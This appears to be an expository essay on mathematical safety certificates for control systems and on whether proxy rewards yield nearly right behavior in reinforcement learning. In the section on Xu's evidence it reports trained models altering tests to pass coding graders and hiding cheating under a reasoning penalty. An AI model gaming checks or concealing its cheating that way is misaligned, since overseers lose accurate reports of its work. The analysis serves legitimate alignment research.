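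In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function built from ReLU units is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Random sampling has the same problem if the certificate relies on Lipschitz constants, and *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. *SCORE* (2026) uses samples to estimate the maximum rate of change of V, instead of covering the region, but its certificate is only statistical and depends on assumptions about how the rate behaves near its maximum.

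Checking a supermartingale with a large Lipschitz constant takes a lot of computation even in low dimensions, and supermartingales for very safe systems tend to have large constants. To prove a 99.9999% chance of avoiding danger, the supermartingale V must be a million times as large at unsafe states as at the start. If V starts at 1 and the nearest unsafe state is a distance of 1 away, V's Lipschitz constant is about a million. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of V, which rises by only 13.8 in this example, and verifies policies at probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

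### A cart and a pole

One of the larger recent checks involves a cart that moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. The state has four dimensions, which are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a barrier function with two hidden layers of 64 units to keep the cart within 2 meters of the center. They checked it over a box of states with positions up to 2.4 meters, speeds up to 3 meters per second, angles up to 30° and angular speeds up to 2 radians per second.

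The method bounds the network, its gradient and the dynamics above and below by linear functions on each small region, instead of using one Lipschitz constant. It splits any region where these bounds are inconclusive. The table compares the cart with a two-dimensional system that has to avoid a disk of radius 0.3.

| System | Dimensions | Checked region | Regions examined | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
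| Point avoiding a disk | 2 | [−3, 3] × [−2, 2] | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | The box described above | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes |

The inequality held throughout both regions. The two extra dimensions multiplied the number of regions by about 660, although the systems and networks also differed. The method is still much faster than its predecessors. On another benchmark, it took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, took 635.

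This barrier function shows only that, for every state in the certified set, some force satisfies the inequality. The inequality is linear in the force, so testing the largest force in each direction is enough to check that such a force exists. But a particular controller is safe only if it applies a suitable force.

### Paths that leave the checked region

A machine can leave the checked region even if V falls at every step. Suppose V = x² + 4y² and the checked region is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 3.24 to 2.25 but ends outside the square. The proof then fails, because nobody has checked what happens there.

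The proof can be repaired by limiting its claim to machines that start with V below 1. Wherever V is below 1, x is between −1 and 1 and y is between −0.5 and 0.5, so these machines can never leave the square. Li and colleagues check a similar condition for learned functions. They check that at every state in the box, either V is at or above a chosen level, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. In continuous time, they check that the velocity doesn't point outward wherever the certified set touches the edge of the box.

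This repair leaves more of the box uncertified in higher dimensions. If the certified set is the largest ball that fits in the box, it fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.25% in ten. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes the same difficulty in training, where almost every random sample falls outside the set of states from which the machine can reach its target.

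The cart-and-pole formula has no edge condition for speed or angle. It requires the barrier function to be negative where the cart is more than 2 meters from the center, but not where the pole reaches 30°. Unless the certified set happens to avoid the speed and angle edges, the pole can tip past 30° while the inequality holds at every checked state. After that, the proof no longer rules out the cart running off the track. An auditor would class the result as repairable, since one further check at the edges would settle the question.

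Some proofs are meant to show that a system returns to x* from any state, however distant. No bounded box contains every state, so V must also grow without bound as the state moves away from x*. Suppose x* = 0 and V(x) = |x|/(1 + x²), and the system halves x if |x| < 1 and doubles it otherwise. V is 0 at 0, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least 20% at every step that starts away from 0. But from 3 the state moves to 6, 12 and 24, while V falls from 0.30 to 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04. V can keep falling as the state grows without bound because V tends to 0 far from the target as well as near it.

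This example satisfies every condition in Li and colleagues' discrete-time theorem, which they state for any region the system never leaves, compact or not. The regions their software checks are boxes, which are compact, so leaving out compactness causes no error there. If V grows without bound as the state moves away from the origin, the states with V below any level form a bounded set, and the compactness argument works again.

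In a random system, noise can also carry the machine out of any box. If the chance of leaving is at least one in a million at every step, the machine has at least a 63% chance of leaving within a million steps, and it eventually leaves with probability 1. A supermartingale then can't be used to prove that the machine stays inside forever with 99% probability. The proof has to cover a fixed number of steps or end when the machine reaches a target.

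Even inside the box, the result applies only to the modeled dynamics. Wei and colleagues suggest treating the difference between the model and the machine as a disturbance with a known maximum size. If V changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and the modeled velocity is wrong by at most 0.05, the true rate of change of V is within 0.05 of the calculated rate. A proof with a margin larger than 0.05 still holds, but someone has to establish that the velocity error is at most 0.05.

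### Jumps and mode switches

The continuous-time inequality applies to smooth motion. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, so a proof also has to show that V does not rise across the jump.

Digital controllers cause jumps too, because they hold each command until the next reading. Suppose a controller sets the velocity to −x. The function V = x² then changes at a rate of −2x², so the continuous-time proof works. If a device instead reads x once every h seconds, the next state is (1 − h)x. The state shrinks by 10% at each step when h = 0.1, but when h = 2.5 it is multiplied by −1.5 and its magnitude grows without bound. For this device, the analyst should check the discrete-time inequality.

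Switching between controllers can be unstable even if each is stable on its own. Suppose mode A sends (x, y) to (0, 2x) and mode B sends it to (2y, 0). Either mode alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the modes alternate, starting with A, the state (1, 0) moves to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, doubling its distance from (0, 0) at each step.

Mode A has the valid Lyapunov function 3|x| + |y|, and mode B has |x| + 3|y|. On the path above, A's function falls from 3 to 2, but B's function is 6 when the system switches to B. B's function then falls to 4, at which point A's function is 12. Each step lowers the current mode's function by a third, but each switch triples the value. A single function that falls in every mode would repair the proof, but none exists here. Another repair is to require the system to stay in each mode for at least two steps, since two steps in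 the same mode bring the state to (0, 0).

The hypotheses may exclude these cases implicitly. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the velocity is continuously differentiable, meaning that its rate of change with the state is continuous. This excludes mode switches and most controllers built from ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks.

### Goals that no continuous controller can reach

Sometimes a certificate is missing because the goal is impossible. In 1983 Roger Brockett proved a necessary condition for a continuous controller that uses only the current state to bring a system to a target and keep it there. The system must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity using only states and commands close to those at the target.

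A wheeled robot that has to park at a given position and heading fails this condition. If it drives at speed v with heading θ and turns at rate ω, its position and heading change at the rates

(v cos θ, v sin θ, ω)

Let the target heading be θ = 0. The robot can produce the velocity (0, ε, 0), a small sideways slide, only if v cos θ = 0 and v sin θ = ε. That requires a heading of 90° or −90°, which is not close to 0. So no continuous controller of this kind can park the robot, although a human driver can park a car.

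The proof relies on Brouwer's theorem. In outline:

1. If a continuous controller worked, paths would flow inward across the edge of some region around the target, which one could bend into a ball.
2. The edge is compact, so the inward speed has a positive minimum there. Subtracting a small enough constant velocity p everywhere leaves the flow inward.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, the altered system has a state in the region where it is at rest.
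4. At that state, the original velocity is exactly p. The controller therefore produces every small velocity.

The same argument shows that a continuous controller cannot make the robot settle into a small ball around the target, so leaving out such a ball does not help. A neural network with the usual activation functions is continuous, so longer training would not produce a certificate.

Designers can drop continuity by letting the controller switch between maneuvers, or let its commands depend on time as well as state. They can also change the goal, for example to following a straight path at constant speed v. The robot then only has to correct its distance from the path and its heading, which change at the rates (v sin θ, ω). These rates can take any pair of small values, so Brockett's obstacle no longer applies. One of Wei and colleagues' six test systems is a robot of this type following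 a path.

### Decisions that have a deadline

In the examples so far, a proof assumed continuity that the system might lack. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, describes the opposite problem, in which a physical system's continuity prevents it from doing what its designers want. His principle is that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision by a fixed deadline if its input varies continuously.

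In Lamport's example, a donkey starts somewhere between two bales of hay, which are at positions 0 and 1. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. Suppose its position after t seconds depends continuously on its starting point. Then, by the intermediate value theorem, some starting point leaves it halfway between the bales at time t, and by continuity, nearby starting points also leave it short of both. This holds for every t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

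The same argument applies to a driver who stops at a railway crossing and must either cross or wait. A driver who arrives early enough has crossed before the train comes, and one who arrives when the train is already there waits on the near side. For some range of arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train arrives.

The common suggestion that the driver wait when unsure doesn't remove the problem, Lamport argues, because the driver must then decide whether they are unsure, which is another discrete decision. Random noise doesn't remove it either. Vibration makes it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if someone places the ball at random, vibration is as likely to keep it up as to knock it off.

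Giving up the deadline helps if the system can stop safely while it decides. A driver heading for a tree can slow down continuously, stop in front of it, and take as long as necessary to choose a side. An airplane approaching a balloon cannot stop. If an airplane that starts far enough to the left, right, above or below always passes the balloon on that side, then some starting position leads to a collision. Lamport's proof uses Brouwer's theorem, much like the argument that a continuous filter on a disk must reach the worst prompt.

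Computers usually avoid the problem because each stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, so the set of inputs is not connected. But if a computer reads a signal from another device while the signal is changing, the voltage can be anywhere between those ranges. Engineers call a circuit that must decide in this situation an arbiter.

The best reply to Lamport's principle is that the chance of a late decision can be made negligible, and Lamport agrees that it can. In a simple model, an arbiter starts at an offset u from its balance point, and its offset at time t is u · e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. The arbiter decides when the offset reaches 1 or −1. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that the arbiter is still undecided at time t is e^(−t/τ).

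With a billion decisions per second and a wait of 30τ, the model predicts one failure about every three hours. Waiting 50τ reduces this to one about every 160,000 years. The circuit does not always decide in time, but its stated failure probability can be low enough for almost any purpose.

That probability depends on how often inputs fall near the balance point. Lamport notes that a test circuit designed to find such inputs can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds, though it normally decides within a microsecond. An average failure rate therefore gives little protection against someone who can choose the inputs.

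## Checking an argument from reward to behavior

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning usually have only a proxy for the true reward, such as a model of human ratings or a program that checks answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of training on a proxy, which is that if the proxy is good, raising the proxy reward should also raise the true reward. Someone arguing that a system is safe may rely on the stronger claim that a nearly right reward yields nearly right behavior.

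That claim means that a map from rewards to policies is continuous. The theorems about hackable rewards don't prove or disprove it, because they show only that two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may produce neither policy. Testing the claim requires knowing how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

### From reward to value

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, breaks the map into steps and checks the continuity of each. The optimal value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

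Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the best action in the next state)

The right side turns any guess at Q into a new guess, and this map has Lipschitz constant γ. Since γ < 1, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one solution.

Now suppose two reward functions never differ by more than ε, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal values. The immediate rewards contribute at most ε to D. The future contributes at most γD, because changing every option's value by at most D changes the value of the best option by at most D. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

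D ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

Optimal value is therefore Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the constant is 100, so a reward error of 0.02 can change a value by 2. For example, adding 0.02 to every reward raises every value by 2 but leaves every ranking of actions unchanged.

### From value to action

The set of best actions is only upper hemicontinuous in the reward. To prove this, Xu takes rewards that converge to R and a best action under each, and supposes these actions converge to a. Each action is at least as good as any other action b under its own reward. Values vary continuously, so in the limit a is at least as good as b under R. A small change from R can remove actions from the set, but it cannot add one that was clearly worse under R. Compactness of the action space ensures that a best action exists and that some subsequence of the best actions converges.

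With finitely many actions, we can calculate how small a reward error must be to leave the choice of best actions safe. If the best actions in a state beat all others by a gap g, no other action can become best if every action's value changes by less than g/2. A reward error changes these values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times its size, so an error below (1 − γ)g/2 is small enough. This bound has the same form as the certified radius of a classifier, with g as the margin and 1/(1 − γ) as the Lipschitz constant. If every state has a single best action, the best policy doesn't change as long as the reward error is below the smallest radius across all states.

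If two actions tie for best, the radius within which the choice stays the same is zero. Xu proves that, with finitely many actions, a rule that always picks a single best action is discontinuous at any reward that produces such a tie. Suppose the rule picks a₁ when a₁ and a₂ tie. Xu raises the value of a₂ by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and uses the Bellman equation to find the reward that gives these values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and under it a₂ is the only best action, so the choice switches to a₂ however small ε is. A rule that randomizes evenly over the tied actions is also discontinuous, because breaking a tie among m actions moves a share (m − 1)/m of the probability.

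This also matters when two actions are only nearly tied. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions worth 1.00 and 0.99, and a reward error of 0.02 raises the second to 1.01. If the agent picks the action with the higher reward, it switches from always taking the first action to always taking the second.

If the action set is finite, any rule that names a single action for each reward function must jump somewhere, unless it names the same action for every reward function. A reward function is a list of real numbers, one for each state and action, and such lists form a connected space. A continuous map from a connected space to a discrete one gives the same output everywhere. Every map from a discrete space is continuous, but that doesn't prevent the jump, because the rule's inputs are reward functions and only its outputs are discrete. With a continuum of actions, the best action can vary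 continuously with the reward. For example, if an arm earns −(a − t)² for turning to angle a, the best angle is t, which
 moves smoothly as t changes.

A computer also rounds rewards, so the map from reward to behavior is trivially continuous. But its Lipschitz constant can be in the millions, as with a network in floating-point arithmetic, because the smallest possible change to a tied reward can reverse the choice.

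### What a jump costs

In the example, the switch lowers the agent's true reward by 0.01. A general bound limits this loss. If the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than ε, then no policy's total reward differs by more than ε/(1 − γ) between the two. The proxy can therefore overstate the total reward of the policy it ranks highest by at most ε/(1 − γ), and understate that of the truly best policy by at most the same amount, so the regret from choosing the proxy's top policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves bounds of this kind for any norm on reward functions.

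The argument therefore holds if "nearly right behavior" means earning nearly as much true reward, but fails if it means taking nearly the same actions. If two actions earn almost the same reward but differ in a way that matters, the true reward should include that difference. Then either the actions were not close to tied or the proxy's error was not small.

The weak point is the assumption that the proxy "never differs by more than ε". Developers usually know a reward model's average error on some dataset, and optimization can lead an agent to actions where the error is much larger. Suppose one action makes up 1% of the data and the proxy overrates it by 1, while every other estimate is exact. The mean squared error is then 0.01. But if the overrated action now looks best, the agent takes it every time and can get almost 1 less true reward than the best action would give.

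*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learner can avoid this in general. For any learning method, there is a true reward for which regret is of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. ε is a squared error, and C reflects how much more often a policy may take an action than the action appears in the data. In the example, C is 100 and ε is 0.01, so √(Cε) = 1. Because of the square root, cutting the squared error to a hundredth cuts this bound only to a tenth.

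One repair limits how far the policy moves from a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 over the situations the reference policy visits. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations, the guarantee takes this form:

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the reference policy's. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of about 0.63. A policy that spends all its time in situations that make up 1% of the reference policy's visits has χ² = 99, so the proxy gain must exceed 4.3 before the formula guarantees any true gain. Training with the χ² penalty gave a better true reward in each of several reward-hacking environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*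 (2026) builds on the same framework. The guarantee depends on r, which developers can only estimate because they do not have the true reward for every situation.

Even a uniform bound on the error in a reward can mislead if we compare it with the largest reward instead of the average reward a policy can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that maximizes its average reward per step. The proxy gives its largest reward, M, at the real goal, but it also wrongly gives M/20 for staying at a stepping stone on the way. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long time in a state with little reward. If the agent could collect M only once in 100 steps, its average would be M/100, so staying at the stepping stone would look five times as good under the proxy while achieving nothing.

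Scale causes a related problem, because doubling every reward changes the distance between two reward functions but not the behavior they favor. The distances in *STARC* (2023) remove differences that don't affect behavior before comparing rewards, and they give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains a version in which a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so a proxy has to be much closer to the true reward than a typical reward function is before the bound is useful.

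### Softening the choice

An agent can avoid the jump by never committing fully to one action. Under a softmax rule, it takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α is a temperature. This is the best policy for an agent that also earns a bonus of α times its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Xu proves that if two rewards differ by at most ε, the softmax probability of any set of actions changes by at most

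ε / (2α(1 − γ))

This method, called entropy regularization, therefore restores Lipschitz continuity. The proof replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version. The new equation still has Lipschitz constant γ, so values still change by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under the softmax rule, a change of D in the values changes the probabilities by at most D/(2α).

For the two actions worth 1.00 and 0.99, the bound at temperature 0.1 is 0.1. The actual change is half that, because the error affects only one action. The table gives the probability of the first action and the average true reward the agent loses by not always taking it.

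| Temperature | Probability, right reward | Probability, wrong reward | Loss, right reward | Loss, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0027 | 0.0073 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 0.000001 | 0.0100 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent is stable because it hardly distinguishes the two actions. At 0.001 it distinguishes them well, but the reward error reverses its behavior almost as completely as before. No temperature makes it prefer the right action under the wrong reward, since softmax always gives the higher-valued action the higher probability.

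Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, work out how much reward regularization loses. A general bound limits the loss, as a discounted average per step, to the temperature α times the divergence of a best policy from the reference policy. This bound is at most α · ln N if the reference policy chooses evenly among N actions. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss eventually falls much faster as α decreases, roughly like e^(−Δ/α), where Δ depends on the gap between the best actions and the next best. The table shows this faster fall between temperatures 0.01 and 0.001, where α drops below the gap of 0.01.

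With a large vocabulary, sampling at a nonzero temperature can greatly reduce how often the agent chooses the best token. Suppose one token out of 100,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the best token is about 22,000 times as likely as any other single token, but the agent chooses it only 18% of the time.

Developers of language models therefore usually penalize divergence from a reference model (a KL penalty) instead of rewarding entropy. Tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability then stay unlikely unless they have a much higher value. Xu's argument gives the same stability bound, with the penalty's coefficient in place of α.

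Entropy is one of many penalties that make the best choice unique and Lipschitz in the values. Any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, has this effect, and *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses this general fact. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) studies penalties under which the solution always lies strictly inside the set of options. When the options are probabilities over actions, every action then keeps some probability, including any that nobody wants. For example, with an entropy penalty at temperature 0.1, an action worth 0 is chosen about 45 times in a million when the only alternative is worth 1.

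Stability also doesn't make the reward correct. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for learning with a KL penalty when the reward model's error is limited at every point. According to the paper, the penalty alone can fail if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common.

### The hypotheses and real text

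Xu assumes that the spaces of states and actions are compact, that rewards and transitions are continuous, and that γ < 1. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Xu caps the length of the text, which makes both spaces finite. The compactness and continuity assumptions then hold automatically, even for a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

In the discussion section, Xu therefore attributes the trouble with pass-or-fail rewards to ties, which are where the choice of action jumps. Thousands of different answers may pass, and all of them earn exactly 1.

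Without a cap on length, the set of texts is infinite and, under edit distance, no longer compact. It becomes compact if we treat texts as close when they share a long opening and add infinite texts as limits. But then a reward of 1 for texts that end and 0 for texts that never end is discontinuous, because ever longer finite texts can converge to an infinite one.

Neither fix is necessary, because a compact state space is convenient for this argument but not required. If rewards are bounded and γ < 1, the Bellman equation still has exactly one bounded solution and the Lipschitz proof still works. The next token comes from a finite list, so a best token always exists. Compactness would matter if the model chose a whole text in one action, since an infinite list of texts may have no best member.

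The discount factor matters more. If developers do not discount, γ = 1 and the constant 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. The argument can be repaired when a single reward comes at the end of the text, because an error of at most ε in that reward changes every value by at most ε, however long the text is. If there is a reward at every token, the errors can add up, and the bound grows with the length of the text.

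The softmax theorem has a smaller gap. Its statement allows any compact action space, but the proof sums over a finite list of actions. The proof covers tokens, but extending it to a robot that can apply any force within a range requires integrals.

### Does the evidence show cliffs?

Most of Xu's evidence comes from other people's experiments, which Xu reinterprets. In one, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed, and attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. In another, a penalty for suspicious reasoning led a model to hide its cheating. In a third, training a 7-billion-parameter model for correct math answers raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of questions on which it followed every instruction fell from about 16% to 10.5%.

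These are good examples of incomplete rewards, but they do not test continuity, because the theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes in the reward and leaving out honesty or obedience is a large one. A separate result from Xu fits these cases better and does not require a discontinuity. Xu shows that a policy is suboptimal for the full reward if, in some state it reaches, an action that is best under the training reward would earn more of the missing reward than the policy does.

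Even the example that looks most like a small change to the reward may not be small. Xu describes a method that controls how long a model reasons by subtracting 0.0003 from its reward for each token above or below a target. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, while the reward for being correct is 1.

Xu's own experiments are closer to the theorem. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on three kinds of prompts, each with its own reward model. Slightly modifying only the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts also shifted scores, although that changes the data rather than the reward models.

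The paper does not measure how much the modified reward model's scores changed, and it compares only one trained model per condition. Xu notes elsewhere that training noise makes results vary between runs, so some of the shift may be unrelated to the reward. The training also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. By the stability bound, the best policy for that objective is a continuous function of the reward, so the experiment could reveal at most a steep change in the policy, not a discontinuity. But a steep change is as bad as a discontinuity for most purposes, and with such a small coefficient, the bound for a single choice becomes useless once the reward error exceeds 0.002.

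Xu acknowledges that the work lacks systematic empirical tests of the theory. A better test would apply reward changes of several known sizes, with and without a penalty, and repeat each run enough times to separate the effect from noise.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when the proxy omits something people care about. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. The hypotheses are:

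- Utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so that attributes compete for resources.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and it omits at least one.
- The robot raises the proxy as far as feasibility allows.

They prove that omitting attributes from the proxy can lower utility without limit if and only if, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. In that case, for every such proxy and every u, utility ends up at or below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

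The forward half of the proof uses the extreme value theorem. Among feasible states with utility at least u, some state has the highest proxy score, because the set is compact and the proxy is continuous. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy eventually exceeds the highest score possible with utility at least u, and from then on utility stays below u.

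Suppose a recommendation system affects engagement x and well-being y. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 2, and the proxy is x alone. The system starts at x = −2 and y ≈ 0.8, with utility −1.2. As it shifts resources to engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 0 at x = y = 0, then falls. If the floor for well-being is −10, the system ends with utility −9, and if the floor is −100, it ends with −99. Lowering well-being from −10 to −100 raises engagement by only 0.0007.

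This is consistent with the regret bound, because the proxy's error equals y, which can be as large as 100. Omitting even one feature may change the reward enormously.

Each hypothesis matters, and changing the example shows how:

- **A higher floor.** If well-being cannot fall below −1, the system ends with utility −0.4, which is better than where it started.
- **No competition for resources.** If the constraint is only that neither attribute exceeds 1, C is no longer strictly increasing. The system can raise x to 1 without touching y.
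- **No compactness.** If the constraint is x + y ≤ 0, the feasible states with utility at least u form an endless strip. Maximizing x takes one unit of y for each unit of x, and utility ends at 0.
- **No continuum.** If x and y must be whole numbers, x cannot exceed 0, and the system can reach that with y = 0 and utility 0. In steps of 0.1, the highest x is 0.9, which forces y down to −3 and utility to −2.1. In steps of 0.01, utility falls to −5.2.

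Without compactness, not every proxy is guaranteed to cause harm, but some can still be ruinous. With the constraint x + y ≤ 0 and utility x + 2y, maximizing x alone lowers utility to the minimum value of y, while maximizing y alone raises it. On a grid, the harm that the proxy forces is limited, but the limit rises as the steps get finer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration violates their hypothesis that the constraint is strictly increasing. It has four attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The square of a negative number falls as the number rises toward 0, so the constraint decreases there. Maximizing the sum of only two attributes leaves the other two at 0 and gives a utility of 14.1, when 20 is possible. This loss does not grow, however low the floor on the attributes is set.

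Whether the compactness condition holds in the real world is an empirical question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough, under some technical conditions. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of constraint used, and require it to fall toward 0 as the attribute grows. This is plausible for engagement or revenue. The assumption that attributes can fall very low is harder to defend, since many things people value can't fall below zero.

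They also give two repairs. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. This requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, people keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the most sensitive attributes. If the robot wastes no resources, utility then rises within some neighborhood of the current state, and people must update the proxy before the robot leaves that neighborhood. In the example, people would reward engagement until x = y = 0 and then stop the system.

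## Checking that a best policy exists

Xu's argument from reward to behavior compares the best actions under two rewards. These best actions exist because the agent chooses from a finite list and discounts the future. Many other arguments begin with "the optimal agent would" but include no such condition. If no policy is optimal, any claim about "every optimal agent" is vacuously true, so the argument supports no conclusion about a real agent.

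### A button with no best time to press

Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it gives 0. As in the earlier game of naming a number, no choice of n is best, because a larger n always gives a higher reward. An agent that waited at every step for this reason would never press the button and would receive 0.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this game as a warning. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and picks the policy with the highest expected total reward.

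To find the condition that fails, we need a distance between policies. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets the distance between two policies that first differ at step T to e^(−T), so policies are close if they agree for a long time. The policies "press at step n" then converge to "never press" as n grows, because they agree with it until step n. Their rewards converge to 1, but the reward for "never press" is 0, so the value is discontinuous there. The space of policies is compact, so the condition that fails is continuity.

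No choice of distance makes the policy space compact while keeping the value continuous, because the extreme value theorem would then guarantee a best policy, and none exists. Near-best policies still exist, so an argument that needs only one of these still works.

### How discounting supplies an optimum

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for an agent with finitely many actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ below 1, the proof runs as follows:

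1. There are finitely many ways to behave during the first t steps, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover the space of policies.
2. If the policies in a sequence agree for longer and longer, the actions they agree on define a limit policy. The space therefore has no missing limits, and with step 1 this makes it compact.
3. All rewards after the first t steps are together worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Two policies that agree for t steps cannot differ in value by more than that, so value is continuous.
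4. By the extreme value theorem, some policy has the highest value.

With γ = 0.99, policies that agree for 1,000 steps differ in value by at most 0.0043. In the button game, pressing at step n is now worth γⁿ(1 − 1/n), which is highest at steps 10 and 11, where it is 0.814. As n grows, this tends to 0, the value of never pressing, so the value no longer jumps in the limit. In general, the best step is about 1/√(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.9999 and grows without bound as γ approaches 1. An argument about when an optimal agent will act can therefore depend heavily on a discount factor that someone picked for convenience.

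Lattimore and Hutter also state the theorem for agents that do not discount, provided that the expected reward still to come tends to 0 under every policy. The undiscounted button game meets this condition, because an agent has nothing left to earn once it has pressed, and an agent that never presses has nothing to come at any step. But the game has no best policy. The proof works only if the remaining reward tends to 0 at a common rate for all policies, and the game has no such rate because the policy "press at step n" still has almost 1 to come until step n. Adding the common rate as a hypothesis repairs the theorem. Discount weights with a finite sum guarantee a common rate, so the theorem still holds in the usual discounted case.

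The argument does not need full continuity. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent never breaks a certain rule and 0 otherwise. Histories with a first breach at step n have utility 0, but as n grows they converge to a history without a breach, which has utility 1, so utility jumps up in the limit. On a compact space, only downward jumps can prevent a function from having a maximum, so a best policy exists for this goal even without discounting.

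### An agent that keeps changing its plan

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next. Pressing a button earns a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step the agent has a best plan, which is to wait one step and then press. But it makes the same plan again at the next step, so it never presses and never earns anything. This failure doesn't require an infinite future, since the agent will also have earned nothing if someone switches it off without warning after a million steps.

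An agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, at every age, the weights it gives to future rewards are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting (γᵗ) meets this condition. Small departures, such as rounding errors, do little harm because the sum of the changes in the weights limits the loss.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game has an equilibrium, again by compactness. They cut the game off at later and later steps, solve each finite version, and take a convergent subsequence of the solutions. The agent that looks two steps ahead has exactly two equilibria, pressing at odd steps and pressing at even steps, and the theorem does not determine which one it follows.

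### The procrastination paradox

An agent may also leave the button alone forever when a best policy plainly exists. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out this problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had described in 2013. Their agent wants someone to press the button at some time and doesn't care when, so pressing now is as good as anything. It presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons:

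1. If I wait, I will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code.
2. I will then either press, or have a proof that the button gets pressed even if I wait again.
3. Whatever I prove then is true.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can wait now.

The same reasoning is available at every step, and the button stays unpressed.

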